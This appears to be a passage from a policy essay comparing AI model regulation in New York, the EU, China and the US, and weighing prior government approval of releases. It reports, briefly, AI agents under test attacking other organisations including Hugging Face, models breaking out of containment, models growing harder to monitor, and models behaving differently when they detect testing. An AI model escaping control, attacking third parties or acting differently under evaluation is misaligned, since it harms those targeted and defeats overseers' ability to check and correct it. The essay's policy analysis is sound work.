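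The amending law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article and removes the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState adds that the final act omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

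Hochul's concern about specificity was valid, because developers disagree about how to measure catastrophic risk, and a company might have learned only in court that its judgement was unreasonable. But courts also decide whether drivers and surgeons acted unreasonably, and the legislature could have defined the word more closely. The enacted text does not limit how dangerous a released model may be.

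New York's version is still slightly stricter than California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" it, so a framework as loose as OpenAI's could be more likely to fall short in New York. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services will run a new office that can write further rules and require more disclosure.

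From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details, but not safety. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the law gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

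### From a warning to an order in the European Union

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over the model itself. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can intervene after the release and in some cases before it.

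The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, they begin a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. The amendment did not delay the Commission's enforcement powers.

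A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the Commission about a model. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. A warning could lead to an order as follows:

1. **The alert.** The panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's criteria for a model with systemic risk. European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the support of at least a simple majority of the members. They must give reasons and describe the facts.
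2. **The response.** The Commission's AI Office informs a board of national representatives. The Commission then "may" use its powers, according to European Commission's *Article 90*.
3. **The investigation.** The Commission can demand information or evaluate the model.
4. **Talks.** The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
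5. **The order.** Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it from customers.
6. **The fine.** A company that does not comply can lose up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue.

The Commission can disregard the panel's alert, and Article 90 does not require it to reply to the panel or publish the alert. The Commission can also act without an alert, so the panel is useful mainly because it provides expertise and can contradict officials who later claim that nobody warned them.

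The Commission's own review has much more force. Article 93 calls the Commission's demands requests, but the threat of a fine makes them close to orders. Before requesting mitigation, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for a recall, even though a recall is the harsher measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence.

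The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, including its weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work. It chooses the evaluators, who can include members of the scientific panel, and must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, work with access that OpenAI grants.

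The same rules contain the closest thing in Western law to a veto over a release. In urgent cases where a model risks serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must learn about the model in time and make a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the company seems to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court because it appears in the procedural rules and not in Article 93. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the rules took effect.

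### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

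After the summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test attacked other organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that developers had to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

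In November it sent both companies more questions, some contributed by the scientific panel. It asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no qualified alert, and the Commission does not appear to have ordered any company to restrict or withdraw a model.

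It may not have clear authority over the incidents that started the investigation. Zhang Ying (2026) points out in the Chinese publication Internet Law Review that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission could answer that a breakout during testing is evidence of how a company manages the risks of its released models. Regnier insisted that the Act was "fully enforced", but no court has ruled on the point.

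The Commission is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In an open letter to the European Council, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

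The Commission has spent three months asking questions and may still use its stronger powers. Under the Act, it is expected to collect evidence first, and a badly prepared recall could fail in court. But a developer that releases a new model every few months could replace the one under investigation before the Commission finishes.

### China's filing before public launch

China requires some AI services to pass a binding government review before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing. On paper the filing resembles registration, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China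 (the internet regulator) and its local offices examine the application, and the company can't launch until they accept it.

Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company asks its model at least 1,000 questions for the assessment, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

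The regulator counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, so requiring prior permission has not stopped Chinese companies from launching many products. The filing system is weaker evidence that prior permission reduces catastrophic risk, because most of the test concerns what a chatbot says. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding flaws in hospital networks. The rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public, so they would not have covered an escape from a company's own test environment.

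### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The US government has no comparable filing system and has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported.

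Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors will start before they know the standards. This is manageable, because they will need time to learn how each company works. A bigger weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they can lose their licences for approving false accounts. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the agreement.

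The federal government can still act forcefully when it has other legal powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models, a step that no safety law in California or New York could have required.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader and weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because a company that learns how a rival's model escaped can check its own test environment for the same flaw.

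### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, they also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal would provide the conditional approval that the Three Gorges resolution lacked, provided that someone other than the company decided whether its safeguards were adequate.

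OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. It reflects how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and usually falls as developers train larger models on more data.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and he expected a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This seems likely, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could then stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous.

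Measuring perplexity would be the easier part of enforcement. A government institute or an outside tester could do it with access to each company's best internal model. The tester would have to use the same text for every company and keep it secret, since a model that has seen the text in training will predict it too well. Deciding whether safeguards are adequate requires much more judgement. If each company decided for itself, the limits would add little to existing safety frameworks. If the companies judged one another, each would have a reason to hold back its rivals, and competition authorities might object.

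The European Commission has the strongest legal powers for the job, but it cannot compel a company to stop training a model it never offers in Europe. The British and American institutes know the models well, but they depend on developers' cooperation. An agreement would probably need a judge with legal authority in each country that trains frontier models, but the two most important of those countries did not sign the Paris Call.

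### Whether governments should approve models in advance

The best argument for prior approval is that some releases cannot be undone. A recall order from the Commission does little once a developer has published a model's weights. Fines do not repair the damage, and American fines are too small to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a launch.

Prior approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company must satisfy the FDA before it can sell a new medicine. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, officials have to find a violation after the company has made its decision, using the company's own documents. If developers needed a regulator's consent, they would have a strong reason to answer its questions fully and give testers enough time. A report like Apollo's would also go to a regulator with the power to act on it.

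Opponents can reply that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. Drug regulators can rely on controlled trials, but AI models may behave differently when they detect a test. An official would often have to make the same uncertain judgement as the company, with less knowledge of the model. Officials might also refuse approval too often if they expect to be blamed for a disaster but not for delaying a useful product.

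Delay would matter more for AI than for most drugs. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a 60-day review would have taken up most of that interval. Hospitals and software companies that use new models to find security flaws would have had to wait, while attackers could have used any comparable model already available elsewhere. Large companies could also afford the paperwork more easily than new competitors.

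China's filing system allows the state to keep a chatbot off the market because of its answers about the government. A Western regulator could also misuse a broad power over releases for political ends, for example by delaying a release by a company whose owner had criticised the president. Written criteria, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this risk.

Requiring approval only at release would also have missed the Hugging Face attack. Rules covering training and internal use could have caught it, but officials would then have to supervise daily research, which takes far more staff and access.

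The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for models at the highest danger thresholds and for publishing their weights, and weak for routine updates. A government could start with a 30-day notice period. The developer would hand over the finished model and its test results, then launch after 30 days unless the regulator objected with reasons. This would take less time than a full licence, and a release could go ahead even if an overworked regulator didn't respond. The Commission already has the emergency power to object, but the Act does not seem to guarantee it any time to examine the finished model before release.
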